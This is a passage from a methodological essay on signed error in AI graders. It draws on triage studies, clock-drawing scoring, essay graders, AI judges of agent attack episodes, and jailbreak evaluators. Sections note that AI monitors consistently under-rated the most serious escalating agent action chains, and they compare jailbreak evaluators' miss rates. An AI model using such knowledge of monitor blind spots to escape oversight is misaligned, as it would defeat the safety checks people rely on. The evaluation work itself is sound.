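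Sixteen variants of one vignette are not 16 independent cases. With $m$ responses per vignette and a correlation $\rho$ between responses to the same vignette, $n$ responses are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The four counts above imply a $\rho$ of about 0.6, so the 64 responses carry roughly as much information as six. A peer reviewer raised a similar objection, noting that the variations hardly changed the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the tool 960 times.

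The reviewers also worried that the study had so few emergencies, so the researchers added four textbook ones (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta). The tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower under-triage to 17%, but the researchers kept them separate, arguing that the tool recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will progress. That interpretation is plausible, but it rests on two illnesses. The researchers also ran the extra cases more than two weeks later, possibly on an updated model.

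The tool compressed the range of urgency ratings but left their order largely intact. It never sent a non-urgent case to the emergency department, and when it under-rated an emergency, it always assigned "within 24 to 48 hours", one level down. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, was therefore wrong to write that the tool had "effectively inverted clinical risk thresholds".

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that the test required a single recommendation from a single prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions. The prompt did require the tool to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask for more information.

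In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They gave the 60 original vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using four combinations of wording and answer format. For the patient-style wording, a language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping the facts the same. Two AI judges converted prose answers into levels, and the table gives a range where they disagreed.

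| | Original wording, letter | Original wording, prose | Patient wording, prose | Patient wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 vignettes: acceptable level | 81.8% | 80.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Four emergency vignettes: under-triage | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |
| Asthma with readings: sent to emergency | 12 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only: sent to emergency | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
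| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only: sent to emergency | 12 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but emergency under-triage tripled from the lowest column to the highest. The judges scored every under-rated prose answer as "within 24 to 48 hours", although the advice was to be seen the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The scale has no level for same-day care. If the judges had counted same-day advice as an emergency answer, the 50% under-triage rate would have been zero.

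A separate experiment found a larger effect in the opposite direction. On an asthma scenario that the replicators wrote, three models chose the emergency letter in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts, but all three recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 when they answered in prose. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. On the original symptoms-only asthma vignette, answering in prose made the score worse. An earlier version of the paper had argued that format rather than capability drives the failure, but the replicators narrowed that claim after the original vignettes gave the opposite result.

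The replicators show that 52% is not a general rate of missed emergencies, but they did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that it is safe. They also generated new answers for each format instead of re-scoring one set, so the models may really have given different advice in prose. The fairest figure to compare with their 17% is much lower than 52%, because they ran only the basic variant of each vignette, and ChatGPT Health made one error on those four.

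That error was on the asthma attack case with readings, where the original finding is strongest. The patient had low oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and a peak flow of 62% of normal after using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health failed to send this patient to the emergency department in 13 of its 16 variants. The letter format alone can't explain that, because the six other models, given the same prompt and letters, sent the patient there every time.

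The emergency label is more doubtful for the symptoms-only version, which leaves out the carbon dioxide, oxygen and peak-flow readings that Ramaswamy and colleagues use to justify it. In every format, at least two thirds of the six models' answers rated this version below an emergency, and a physician on the replication team did not accept that "emergency" was the only defensible answer. If both asthma vignettes had been labelled with a range rather than a single level, ChatGPT Health's under-triage would have been 5 of 32, or 16%.

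The same problem affects the over-rating the study found. For a sore throat with a negative strep test, the tool advised staying at home in all 16 responses. Without the test result, it advised seeing a doctor in 13 of 16, and the study counted all 13 as errors. Across the non-urgent cases, the tool over-rated urgency in 61 of 64 responses without readings and 22 of 64 with them. Less information should usually widen the range of acceptable answers, so some of this over-rating may come from reference labels that were too mild. One possible example is a young adult with rectal bleeding, where the physicians chose staying at home but the tool advised seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 responses.

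Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have answered the replication publicly, but their pre-publication replies to the journal's reviewers address some of the same points. They defended the fixed letters as a way to score answers reproducibly, conceded that open conversation might produce more hedged advice, and argued that real users' incomplete descriptions would probably make performance worse. On that last point, the replication found that patient-style wording did not worsen performance when the facts stayed the same and the model answered with a letter. But real patients also leave facts out, and neither team tested that in a conversation. Of the prose answers, 60% made emergency care conditional on something the patient had yet to check or report, so the second turn of a conversation may matter a great deal.

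### References that come from other models

Human labels are slow and expensive, so testers often use another AI model's labels as the reference. If the grader and the reference model both over-rate by 0.4 of a level, the identity at the start of this section gives a measured error of zero. All nine models in the hate-speech study flagged comments more readily than the median person did, so using one of them to label cases for another would have hidden much of that tendency. A majority vote of the nine would not have helped. A rule-based program, like the one that labelled the agent episodes, avoids the biases that language models share, but its rules may bias the labels in either direction.

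Models can also affect the result by writing the test cases or judging the answers. A physician checked the 60 patient-style rewrites for the replication and found that eight had changed the content or the urgency, four of them by softening the signs of danger. The team replaced all eight. If a softened case keeps its original label, a grader that rates it correctly will appear to under-rate it. The two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six models tested. On the same six prose answers about ketoacidosis, one judge counted one emergency recommendation and the other counted five.

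Model labels are still useful for finding borderline cases. They can also serve as a reference if people label a random sample of the set and the tester subtracts the average difference between the model's labels and theirs.

### Checks before believing a measured direction

The simplest check is to run the same cases in more than one answer format, including at least one with a fixed set of levels and the one users will see. If the direction of the error changes between formats, the tester should report both results and give more weight to the format in use. This applies to the AcuityBench finding that models give less urgent answers in chat, since an AI judge also had to convert those answers into levels.

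Next, someone should audit how prose answers are converted to levels. They should set the rule for conditional advice ("go now if your glucose is high") before scoring. Scoring the answers under a stricter and a looser rule as well would show how much the result depends on that choice. They should report each judge's scores separately. A person who can't see the judges' labels should then read a sample and record what the model recommended and what it should have recommended. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did this for 15 disputed answers. Their physician agreed with at least one AI judge about what the model had recommended in all 15, but the physician's own choice fell within the benchmark's acceptable range in only 6. This suggests that most of the problems in these answers came from the reference, but one physician and 15 hand-picked answers are not enough to estimate how common that is.

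The last check is to have new raters label a random sample of the test set without seeing the old labels or the grader's answers. Suppose a grader's measured signed error is +0.20, and on 100 re-labelled cases the old labels are milder than the new ones by 0.15 of a level, give or take 0.10. If the new raters are right, the grader's real error is about +0.05 but could be anywhere from −0.05 to +0.15, so the tester does not yet know whether the grader over-rates or under-rates. Re-labelling 400 cases would halve the margin.

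## Measuring over-rating and under-rating level by level

Once every test case has a reference label, the results fit in a table with one row per reference level and one column per level the grader gave. Suppose a test set has 100 cases at each of four levels, and level 4 is the critical one. The grader rates 30 of the level 1 cases as level 2, rates 30 of the level 4 cases as level 3, and gets the rest right.

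| Reference level | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | −0.30 |

Accuracy is 340 out of 400, or 85%. If $g_i$ is the grader's level for case $i$ and $r_i$ the reference level, the mean signed error over all $N$ cases is

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (g_i - r_i)$$

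Here it is exactly zero, because 30 steps up cancel 30 steps down. The last column of the table shows the same average taken separately over the $n_k$ cases at each reference level:

$$e_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,r_i = k} (g_i - k)$$

The overall mean signed error is $\bar{e} = \sum_k \pi_k e_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of cases at level $k$, so it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the grader. Suppose real traffic has 900, 60, 30 and 10 cases at the four levels. The same grader over-rates 270 cases and under-rates 3, so its mean signed error is +0.267 and its accuracy falls to 72.7%. It still misses 3 of the 10 critical cases. An operator who saw only the +0.267 might raise all the level boundaries to compensate, and the grader would then miss more critical cases.

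### The same pattern in emergency triage

In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested two triage tools on 10,030 hospital encounters. They used the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. On a scale numbered this way a higher number is a milder rating, so the tester has to reverse the sign before calling a positive error over-rating. One of the tools was GPT-5.2 with a set of instructions:

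| Recorded ESI level | Encounters | Rated too mild | Rated too severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 1,185 | 67.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 4,872 | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 3,930 | 0.2% | 65.6% |
| 4 and 5 | 43 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 10,030 | 13.1% | 29.5% |

If each over-rating counts as one level, the mean signed error is about +0.16. The tool rated two thirds of the most urgent patients too mild, even though the bottom row suggests it is cautious overall. Some of this gap may be due to missing information, because the nurses who recorded the levels could see the patients and their vital signs and the tool could not. The results would also differ for the general public, since every patient in the set was ill enough for the hospital to admit.

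Heerschap and colleagues also report an "acceptable accuracy", which counts a rating as right if it matches the record or is one level too urgent. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1% on it. This measure takes direction into account but does not penalize one-level over-ratings, so a tool that rated every patient one level too urgent would score 100%.

### What a signed error per level leaves out

Errors can cancel within a level too. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, gave three models 200 synthetic cases of feverish illness, modelled on patients at Nigerian primary health centres. Each model had to choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring the patient that day and referring the patient immediately. The published rates imply these counts:

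| Model | Treat here (40 cases): too severe | Refer today (60): too severe | Refer today (60): too mild | Refer now (100): too mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 34 | 21 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 29 | 77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B were each right on only 5 of the 60 "refer today" cases, but Claude's signed error was +0.78 and Llama's was +0.22. Llama's was smaller because its errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out. In 21 cases, Llama kept a patient at the health centre who needed a hospital. Printing the share rated too severe and the share rated too mild next to the signed error makes such errors visible. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) does this for AI judges of search results, so readers can see at once that the judges rarely rated anything lower than people did.

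At either end of the scale, a grader can err in only one direction. If a grader moves 10% of cases up a level and 10% down wherever the scale allows, its signed error will be zero in the middle, +0.10 at the bottom and −0.10 at the top. Ordinary noise therefore produces small, opposite errors at the two ends, so such errors don't prove range compression. Errors of 67% at one end and 66% two levels away are far too large to be ordinary noise.

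### Misses and false alarms at the cut-off

If an action starts at level $c$, two rates describe how often the grader gets the action wrong:

$$\text{miss rate} = P(g < c \mid r \ge c) \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = P(g \ge c \mid r < c)$$

For the four-level grader, these rates depend entirely on where the cut-off is:

| Action starts at | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0% | 30% |
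| Level 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4 | 30% | 0% |

Although 15% of the grader's ratings are wrong, none of these errors crosses the cut-off at level 3. Error rates calculated at a single cut-off leave out every error that stays on one side of it, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if the operator later moved the cut-off.

Gabriel and Olawuyi's main finding comes from moving the cut-off by one level. The earlier version of their benchmark counted an emergency as caught unless the model answered "treat here", and all three models scored 100%. On what they call strict sensitivity, which counts only "refer now" as correct, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23% and the other two models still scored 100%. The lenient score is not good enough because it also accepts "refer today". According to Gabriel and Olawuyi, a patient given that answer would be asked to come back within 24 hours, a delay that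 is likely to be fatal in bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis.

The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of cases when several levels lie at or above the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is at level 3, and a grader misses 30% of level 3 cases and no level 4 cases. Its overall miss rate is 15% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 22.5% on traffic with three level 3 cases for every level 4 case. If testers report the miss rate for each level, readers can calculate the overall rate for their own traffic.

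### Errors of two or more levels

The share of cases that a grader rates at least $m$ levels too mild is

$$U^{(m)} = P(r - g \ge m)$$

and reversing the subtraction gives the same measure for over-rating. Heerschap and colleagues' second tool, in which a statistical model sets the ESI level, shows why $m = 2$ deserves its own line. It rated 85.1% of the most urgent patients too mild, against 67.1% for GPT-5.2, which makes it look somewhat worse. But it put 45.1% of them at least two levels too low, and GPT-5.2 did so with 1.9%. A patient one level down is still near the front of the queue, while one at level 3 waits with the routine cases. The gap may be larger on new patients, because the researchers had fitted the statistical model to the same encounters.

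*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) applied this measure to 11 models. Each model read simulated triage conversations, built from 1,013 real emergency records, and assigned an ESI level. The models' ranking changed as $m$ went from 1 to 3, so the model that under-rates least often does not always make the fewest severe under-ratings. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer multi-level under-ratings than several open-weight models.

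Zhu and colleagues tested whether models are less confident when they make severe under-ratings, defined as choosing one of the two mildest levels for a patient recorded at one of the two most urgent. Most models with enough of these errors to analyse were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers, so sending only low-confidence ratings to a person would miss many of these errors. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe under-ratings, so a confidence filter might work for them.

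A low rate of large errors may also mean only that the grader avoids part of the scale. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, never used the two mildest levels, so it could not make a severe under-rating by this definition, but it under-rated 40.5% of patients. $U^{(m)}$ also depends only on how many levels an error spans and not on whether it crosses the cut-off, even though a one-level error across the cut-off can do more harm than a two-level error above it.

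### Why the usual scores do not show the sign

Papers on AI graders usually report accuracy, mean absolute error, a rank correlation and weighted kappa. None of these shows which way the errors run. Mean absolute error drops the sign by definition. A rank correlation compares only the order of the cases, so a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. Weighted kappa is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} (j-k)^2\, O_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} (j-k)^2\, E_{jk}}$$

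where $O_{jk}$ is the share of cases with reference level $j$ and rating $k$, and $E_{jk}$ is the share we would expect if ratings and labels were unrelated. Squaring the distance $j-k$ removes the sign.

Comparing the four-level grader with two others on the same 400 cases shows the effect. One raises 30 cases by one level at each of levels 1, 2 and 3. The other lowers 30 cases by one level at each of levels 2, 3 and 4.

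| | Raises cases | Lowers cases | Original grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Mean signed error | +0.225 | −0.225 | 0 |
| Critical cases missed | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The first two graders have identical results on all four usual scores, but one misses no critical cases and the other misses 30. The original grader has the best score on every line except the last.

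Real models can also have similar weighted kappas but under-rate at different rates. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Gemma-4-12B and GPT-5.6 had weighted kappas of 0.404 and 0.400, but Gemma under-rated 45.3% of patients and GPT-5.6 under-rated 37.3%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest kappa, 0.517, but under-rated 41.3% of patients, more than GPT-5.6.

*CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes an AI judge that counted errors in summaries of psychiatric records. Its ranking of the summaries agreed well with a human annotator's (a rank correlation of 0.768), but it reported an average of 4.3 more errors per summary than the annotator upheld. The judge can therefore help decide which summaries to read first, but its counts can't be used as error rates. Because the annotator was ruling on errors the judge had flagged, the comparison is better at detecting false alarms than missed errors.

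Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. On the traffic of 900, 60, 30 and 10, the original grader's kappa falls from 0.93 to 0.59, even though the grader's behaviour hasn't changed. Squaring also gives one-level errors very little weight, even when they are concentrated at one level. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), a human reviewer checked labels on a five-level severity scale and changed 15 of the 19 labels at level 4, raising eight and lowering seven. The quadratic weighted kappa was still 0.97, because the labels at the two ends of the scale were nearly all correct. The unweighted kappa was 0.80.

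A judge's harshness matters less to someone who only wants to choose between judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, estimated how harsh each judge was, subtracted that from its scores and ranked the judges by weighted kappa again. No pair of judges changed places by more than chance would explain. The audit concludes that harshness matters when someone uses the scores themselves, but it could not show that harshness matters for ranking judges. However, weighted kappa is poor at detecting differences in the direction of errors.

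A test of symmetry is more useful here. Bowker's test compares the number of cases with reference level $j$ that the grader put at $k$, written $n_{jk}$, with the number that went the other way:

$$B = \sum_{j<k} \frac{(n_{jk} - n_{kj})^2}{n_{jk} + n_{kj}}$$

On a four-level scale, symmetric errors give a $B$ of about 6 or less on average. The original grader scores 60, so the test detects an imbalance that the grader's mean signed error of zero did not show. *A measure of departure from symmetry via the Fisher-Rao distance* (2024) applies the test alongside weighted kappa to patients' and clinicians' ratings of hardened breast tissue. The kappas, 0.05 and 0.10, showed poor agreement, and the test showed that the disagreements were also asymmetric.

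Bowker's test compares counts rather than rates, so it can miss a large difference in error rates between levels. If a grader raises 27 of 900 level 1 cases and lowers 27 of 60 level 2 cases, the counts match and $B$ is zero, even though the grader gets 3% of level 1 cases and 45% of level 2 cases wrong. The test also squares the differences, so readers still have to get the direction of the errors from the table.

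### Agents' actions: good averages, missed chains

The three judges in Owiredu-Ashley's study of AI agents rated every L6 chain of escalating actions as L4, yet their mean signed errors were only +0.01 to +0.30. They also did well on the usual scores, with weighted kappas from 0.88 to 0.97 and agreement with one another of 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

The judges could miss the chains and still score well because chains were rare. Of the 188 episodes, 94 were L0, 11 were L3, 79 were L4, one was L5 and three were L6. Each judge rated three chains two levels too low, which is six levels in total, or about 0.03 of a level per episode. That is almost all the under-rating in each judge's average. So the judges hardly ever under-rated anything except the most serious cases, which they under-rated every time.

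Whether this matters depends on the cut-off. If a security team reviews everything rated L4 or above, it will see these chains anyway. If an L6 rating triggers a stronger response, such as shutting the agent down, the judges would never trigger it.

The over-rating figures depend on how the episodes were sampled. Owiredu-Ashley kept all 94 episodes above L0 but only 94 of the 316 harmless ones. Most of the over-rating came from harmless episodes that a judge rated as attacks. If all of it came from harmless episodes, GPT-5.5's mean signed error over the full 410 episodes would be about +0.35 instead of +0.20.

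### Evaluators of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers use automated evaluators to decide whether the answer gives the attacker something harmful. Over-rating these answers makes attacks look more dangerous than they are, and under-rating them makes models look safer than they are.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, made the direction of these errors visible early on. They compared nine evaluators with the median of five human raters on 1,361 responses, with scores from 0 (harmless) to 1. Six of the nine show the range:

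| Evaluator | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Absolute error where people saw some harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 |
| PAIR | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| HarmBench | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT (rubric) | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

String matching counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so it gives nonsense the top score. PAIR and the moderation API have nearly the same absolute error, but mostly in opposite directions. PAIR over-rates by 0.18 on average and under-rates by 0.03, while the API over-rates by 0.02 and under-rates by 0.18. They differ more in the last column, which covers only the responses in which people saw some harm. These were only about a quarter of the total, and on them the API was off by 0.761 on average.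 Its overall error was low because it correctly gave scores near zero to the harmless majority.

Those results describe the models and evaluators of 2024. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, performed best. Its accuracy was 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva, which leaves out refusals and so contains more doubtful cases. The developers of JADES also built JailbreakQR, but JADES came first on JailMeter-Eva too.

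Mu reports false-alarm rates but no signed errors. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Evaluator and test set | Successful attacks | False alarms | Misses | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES, JailbreakQR | 211 of 400 | 11 | 20 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| JADES, JailMeter-Eva | 73 of 330 | 10 | 6 | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| StrongREJECT, JailMeter-Eva | 73 of 330 | 15 | 8 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
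| JailbreakBench, JailMeter-Eva | 73 of 330 | 30 | 18 | 11.7% | 24.7% |

JADES counts too few successful attacks on the first set (202 instead of 211) and too many on the second (77 instead of 73), though its error rates hardly differ between the two. The direction of the error changes because attacks succeeded in 53% of the first set but only 22% of the second, so a larger share of the second set consists of failed attacks that could be counted as successes. On JailMeter-Eva, all three evaluators produce more false alarms than misses, so each overstates the attackers' success rate. Yet each is about twice as likely to miss a successful attack as to flag a failed one. The overstatement matters for measuring how well attacks work, while the miss rate matters for using the evaluator to catch harmful answers.

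The two-way comparison loses some information about the direction of errors, because it merges the upper two of the three levels that JailbreakQR's raters used (failed, partly successful and successful). An evaluator that rated every full success as partial would score no worse for it.

### How many critical cases a test needs

A miss rate at the top level is only as good as the number of top-level cases behind it. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

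$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 59 critical cases without a miss, $p_{\max}$ is about 5%, so the grader could still be missing one critical case in 20. The three models that never answered "treat here" to any of Gabriel and Olawuyi's 100 emergencies could each still do so about 3% of the time. The number of cases grows quickly with a stricter standard or a few misses:

| Misses found | Critical cases needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Below 1% |
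|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A random sample needs about 5,900 cases to contain 59 critical ones if 1% of traffic is critical, and 5.9 million if one case in 100,000 is.

The same arithmetic limits what a few bad results can prove. If a judge's true miss rate for L6 chains were 37%, it would miss three out of three about 5% of the time. The three chains in the agent study also came from only two attack tasks, so they provide less information than three unrelated cases would. All three judges failed in the same way, which suggests a real weakness, but we can't tell from the study how large it is.

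Comparing two graders takes even more cases. A tester needs about 435 critical cases per grader to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% miss rate from a 10% one. The tester needs fewer if both graders rate the same cases, because only the cases that one grader catches and the other misses then affect the comparison.

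## Finding out why a grader rates too high or too low

Two graders can both rate 40% of mild cases one level too high and need different repairs. If the first puts cases in the right order but sets the boundaries between levels too low, raising the boundaries can correct it. If the second can't distinguish mild cases from moderate ones, raising them only turns over-ratings into under-ratings. Reference labels that are too low or an unsuitable answer format can produce the same 40% rate, so a tester should rule those out first.

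### Misplaced boundaries

In the psychiatric triage study, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested directly for misplaced boundaries. Two psychiatrists chose 28 pairings of a condition with a risk, such as depression with danger to dependent children. GPT-5.4 wrote one case for each pairing at each of four levels of urgency, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112. Nearly all of the 15 chatbots' errors were over-ratings, and the mean signed error was +0.47 levels. The chatbots over-rated 54% of routine cases, 80% of those that needed care within a week and 48% of those that needed it within 24 to 48 hours. They missed 23 of 415 emergencies.

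Boundaries that are all too low would produce this pattern. But poor discrimination could also cause many errors in the middle of the scale, and accuracy can't distinguish between the two causes.

A rank correlation can show how well a grader orders cases, even if it assigns them the wrong levels. The chatbots' rank correlations with the correct levels (Kendall's tau) ranged only from 0.785 to 0.867, while their accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.6%. The two measures were barely related, so an inaccurate chatbot might order the cases about as well as an accurate one.

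Weilnhammer and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with boundaries and discrimination, much like the one in the first section. Giving each chatbot its own three boundaries, instead of one shared set, added 42 free parameters and improved the fit by 298 on the chi-square scale. Chance alone would improve it by about 42. Also giving each chatbot its own discrimination added 14 parameters and improved the fit by 12, no more than expected by chance.

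Finally, they relabelled each chatbot's four answers in the way that gave the highest accuracy without changing their order, such as reading "within 24 to 48 hours" as "within a week". They fitted the new labels on messages that Claude Opus 4.6 had written from the cases, then applied them to answers about messages that GPT-5.4 had written from the same cases. Average accuracy across the 13 chatbots still available rose from 51.4% to 68.2%. All 13 improved, and none caught fewer emergencies.

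A translation adds no information about any case, so those 17 points must come from information the ratings already held. But it can't separate cases that received the same answer, and GPT-5.4 answered "immediately" for all 28 emergencies and for 21 of the 28 cases that could have waited 24 to 48 hours. The test also reused the same 112 cases, so the gain on new cases could be smaller.

Some of the apparent over-rating came from the reference labels. Fifty clinicians rated the cases independently, and on 62 cases at least three quarters of the raters agreed on a level. On those cases, the chatbots' over-rating rate was 36.1% against the original labels but 23.1% against the clinicians' labels, a drop of more than a third. Most of the remaining errors were still over-ratings, with 214 over-ratings and 37 under-ratings.

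### Range compression

Two of the 15 chatbots have a different problem that is not visible in the overall average. The table shows how often four of the chatbots chose the correct level.

| Chatbot | Routine | Within a week | 24 to 48 hours | Immediately | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 7% | 25% | 100% | +0.65 |
| Grok-4 | 68% | 48% | 75% | 96% | +0.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 14% | 93% | 79% | +0.39 |
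| Qwen3-235B | 29% | 14% | 82% | 71% | +0.37 |

GPT-5.4 sets all its boundaries too low. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B also over-rate most mild cases, but they account for 14 of the 23 missed emergencies too. They set their lower boundaries too low and their top one too high, so they rate some milder cases and some emergencies as "24 to 48 hours". These errors partly cancel in the mean signed error, which makes the two models look better calibrated than GPT-5.4.

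The clock-drawing test shows that a grader can compress its ratings and still get a good score. A patient draws a clock face showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing for signs of cognitive impairment. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI models as graders on 597 drawings, about 100 at each score from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Lower scores mean more severe impairment, so a score that is too high under-rates the impairment.

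GPT-5 came within one level on 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best model Zhang and colleagues trained specially for the task (91%). But it raised 57 of the 97 zeros to 1 and lowered 60 of the 100 fives to 4. Errors toward the middle made up 34.0% of its ratings, against 25.6% for the specially trained model. The same pattern appeared in a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

The errors at the two ends seem to have different causes. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only 2% of those that deserved a 1. It can therefore tell the two apart, but it reserves 0 for drawings worse than the scale requires. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. If the only problem were that its bar for a 5 was too high, it would still give 5s more often to the better drawings. It didn't, so lowering the bar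 would probably turn about as many correct 4s into wrong 5s as it would correct 5s that had been scored too low. This is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' argument that the shortage of 5s must be a scoring tendency, not a failure of perception, because GPT-5 is evidently able to give a 5.

Adding five scored examples of each level to the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy on the fives from 22% to 52%, but on the zeros only from 35% to 41%. This fits the idea that GPT-5 had lacked a clear standard for telling a 5 from a 4.

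These errors may not matter for screening. Zhang and colleagues count a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, so neither a 0 scored as 1 nor a 5 scored as 4 changes the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a more serious error at that cut-off, classing 72% of the intact drawings as impaired, compared with 19% for GPT-5.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five models assign an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level to each of 9,368 short case descriptions made from hospital records. All five used level 1, the most urgent, too rarely. Level 1 made up 16.8% of the cases but only 1.6% of the ratings by Gemini 3 Flash, which put 78% of the true level 1 cases at level 2. Missing information may explain part of this, because the descriptions didn't include how the patient looked or breathed, which a nurse can see.

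Changing the prompt reversed Gemini 3 Flash's error. When Young and Matthews told the model to reason step by step through the complaint, the vital signs and the resources the patient would need, it rated 93% of cases level 1. Its exact accuracy fell from 44.3% to 17.8%, roughly what it would have scored by rating every patient level 1, and its weighted kappa fell from 0.598 to 0.006. So Gemini 3 Flash does not underuse the top of the scale under every prompt. A tester who finds compression should try a second prompt before attributing the compression to the model itself.

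Compression and a general shift can also occur together. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of AI essay graders, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human mark on a thousand-point scale and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. If the compression is symmetric, the judges are about 77 points too harsh overall, and compression moves the scores at each end a further 139 points toward the middle.

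### Rare levels

A grader can under-rate rare cases even if it weighs the evidence perfectly. Suppose that 1% of cases are critical, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of critical cases and 4% of the others. The sign is then 20 times likelier if the case is critical. Among 10,000 cases, 80 critical ones and 396 others show it, so a case with the sign has an 80 in 476 chance of being critical, or 16.8%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases is critical and the evidence is $L$ times likelier in a critical case,

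$$P(\text{critical} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1-\pi)}$$

A grader that reports the more probable of "critical" and "not critical" will call all 476 cases not critical. It will miss every critical case in the set and still be 99% accurate. Before it reports "critical", the probability has to pass 50%, which requires

$$L > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If 1% of cases are critical, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely in a critical case as in a non-critical one to make a case more likely critical than not. The threshold falls to 9 times if 10% of cases are critical and rises to 999 times if 0.1% are.

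This rule moves the level boundary even if the grader's discrimination stays the same. Suppose the grader's readings of non-critical cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its readings of critical cases follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary at which "critical" becomes the more probable answer is

$$z^* = 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If half the cases are critical, the boundary is 1.5 and the grader misses 7% of them. If 1% are critical, it rises to 3.03. Here is how each boundary performs on 10,000 cases of which 100 are critical:

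| Boundary | Critical cases missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| 3.03 | 51 | 12 | 63 |

The higher boundary produces less than a tenth as many errors as the lower one, so a developer who tunes a grader for accuracy will choose it. But it is the worse choice if one miss does more harm than about 15 false alarms.

A grader that reports its average expectation makes a different mistake. If it puts 60% on critical (level 4) and 40% on medium (level 2), the average is 3.2, which rounds to high (level 3), a level to which it gave no probability. Averaging pulls ratings down at the top of the scale and up at the bottom, so it compresses the range. When most traffic is mild, the mild cases can help a tester tell compression from the rare-level effect, because compression over-rates them and a grader that reports the most probable level has no reason to.

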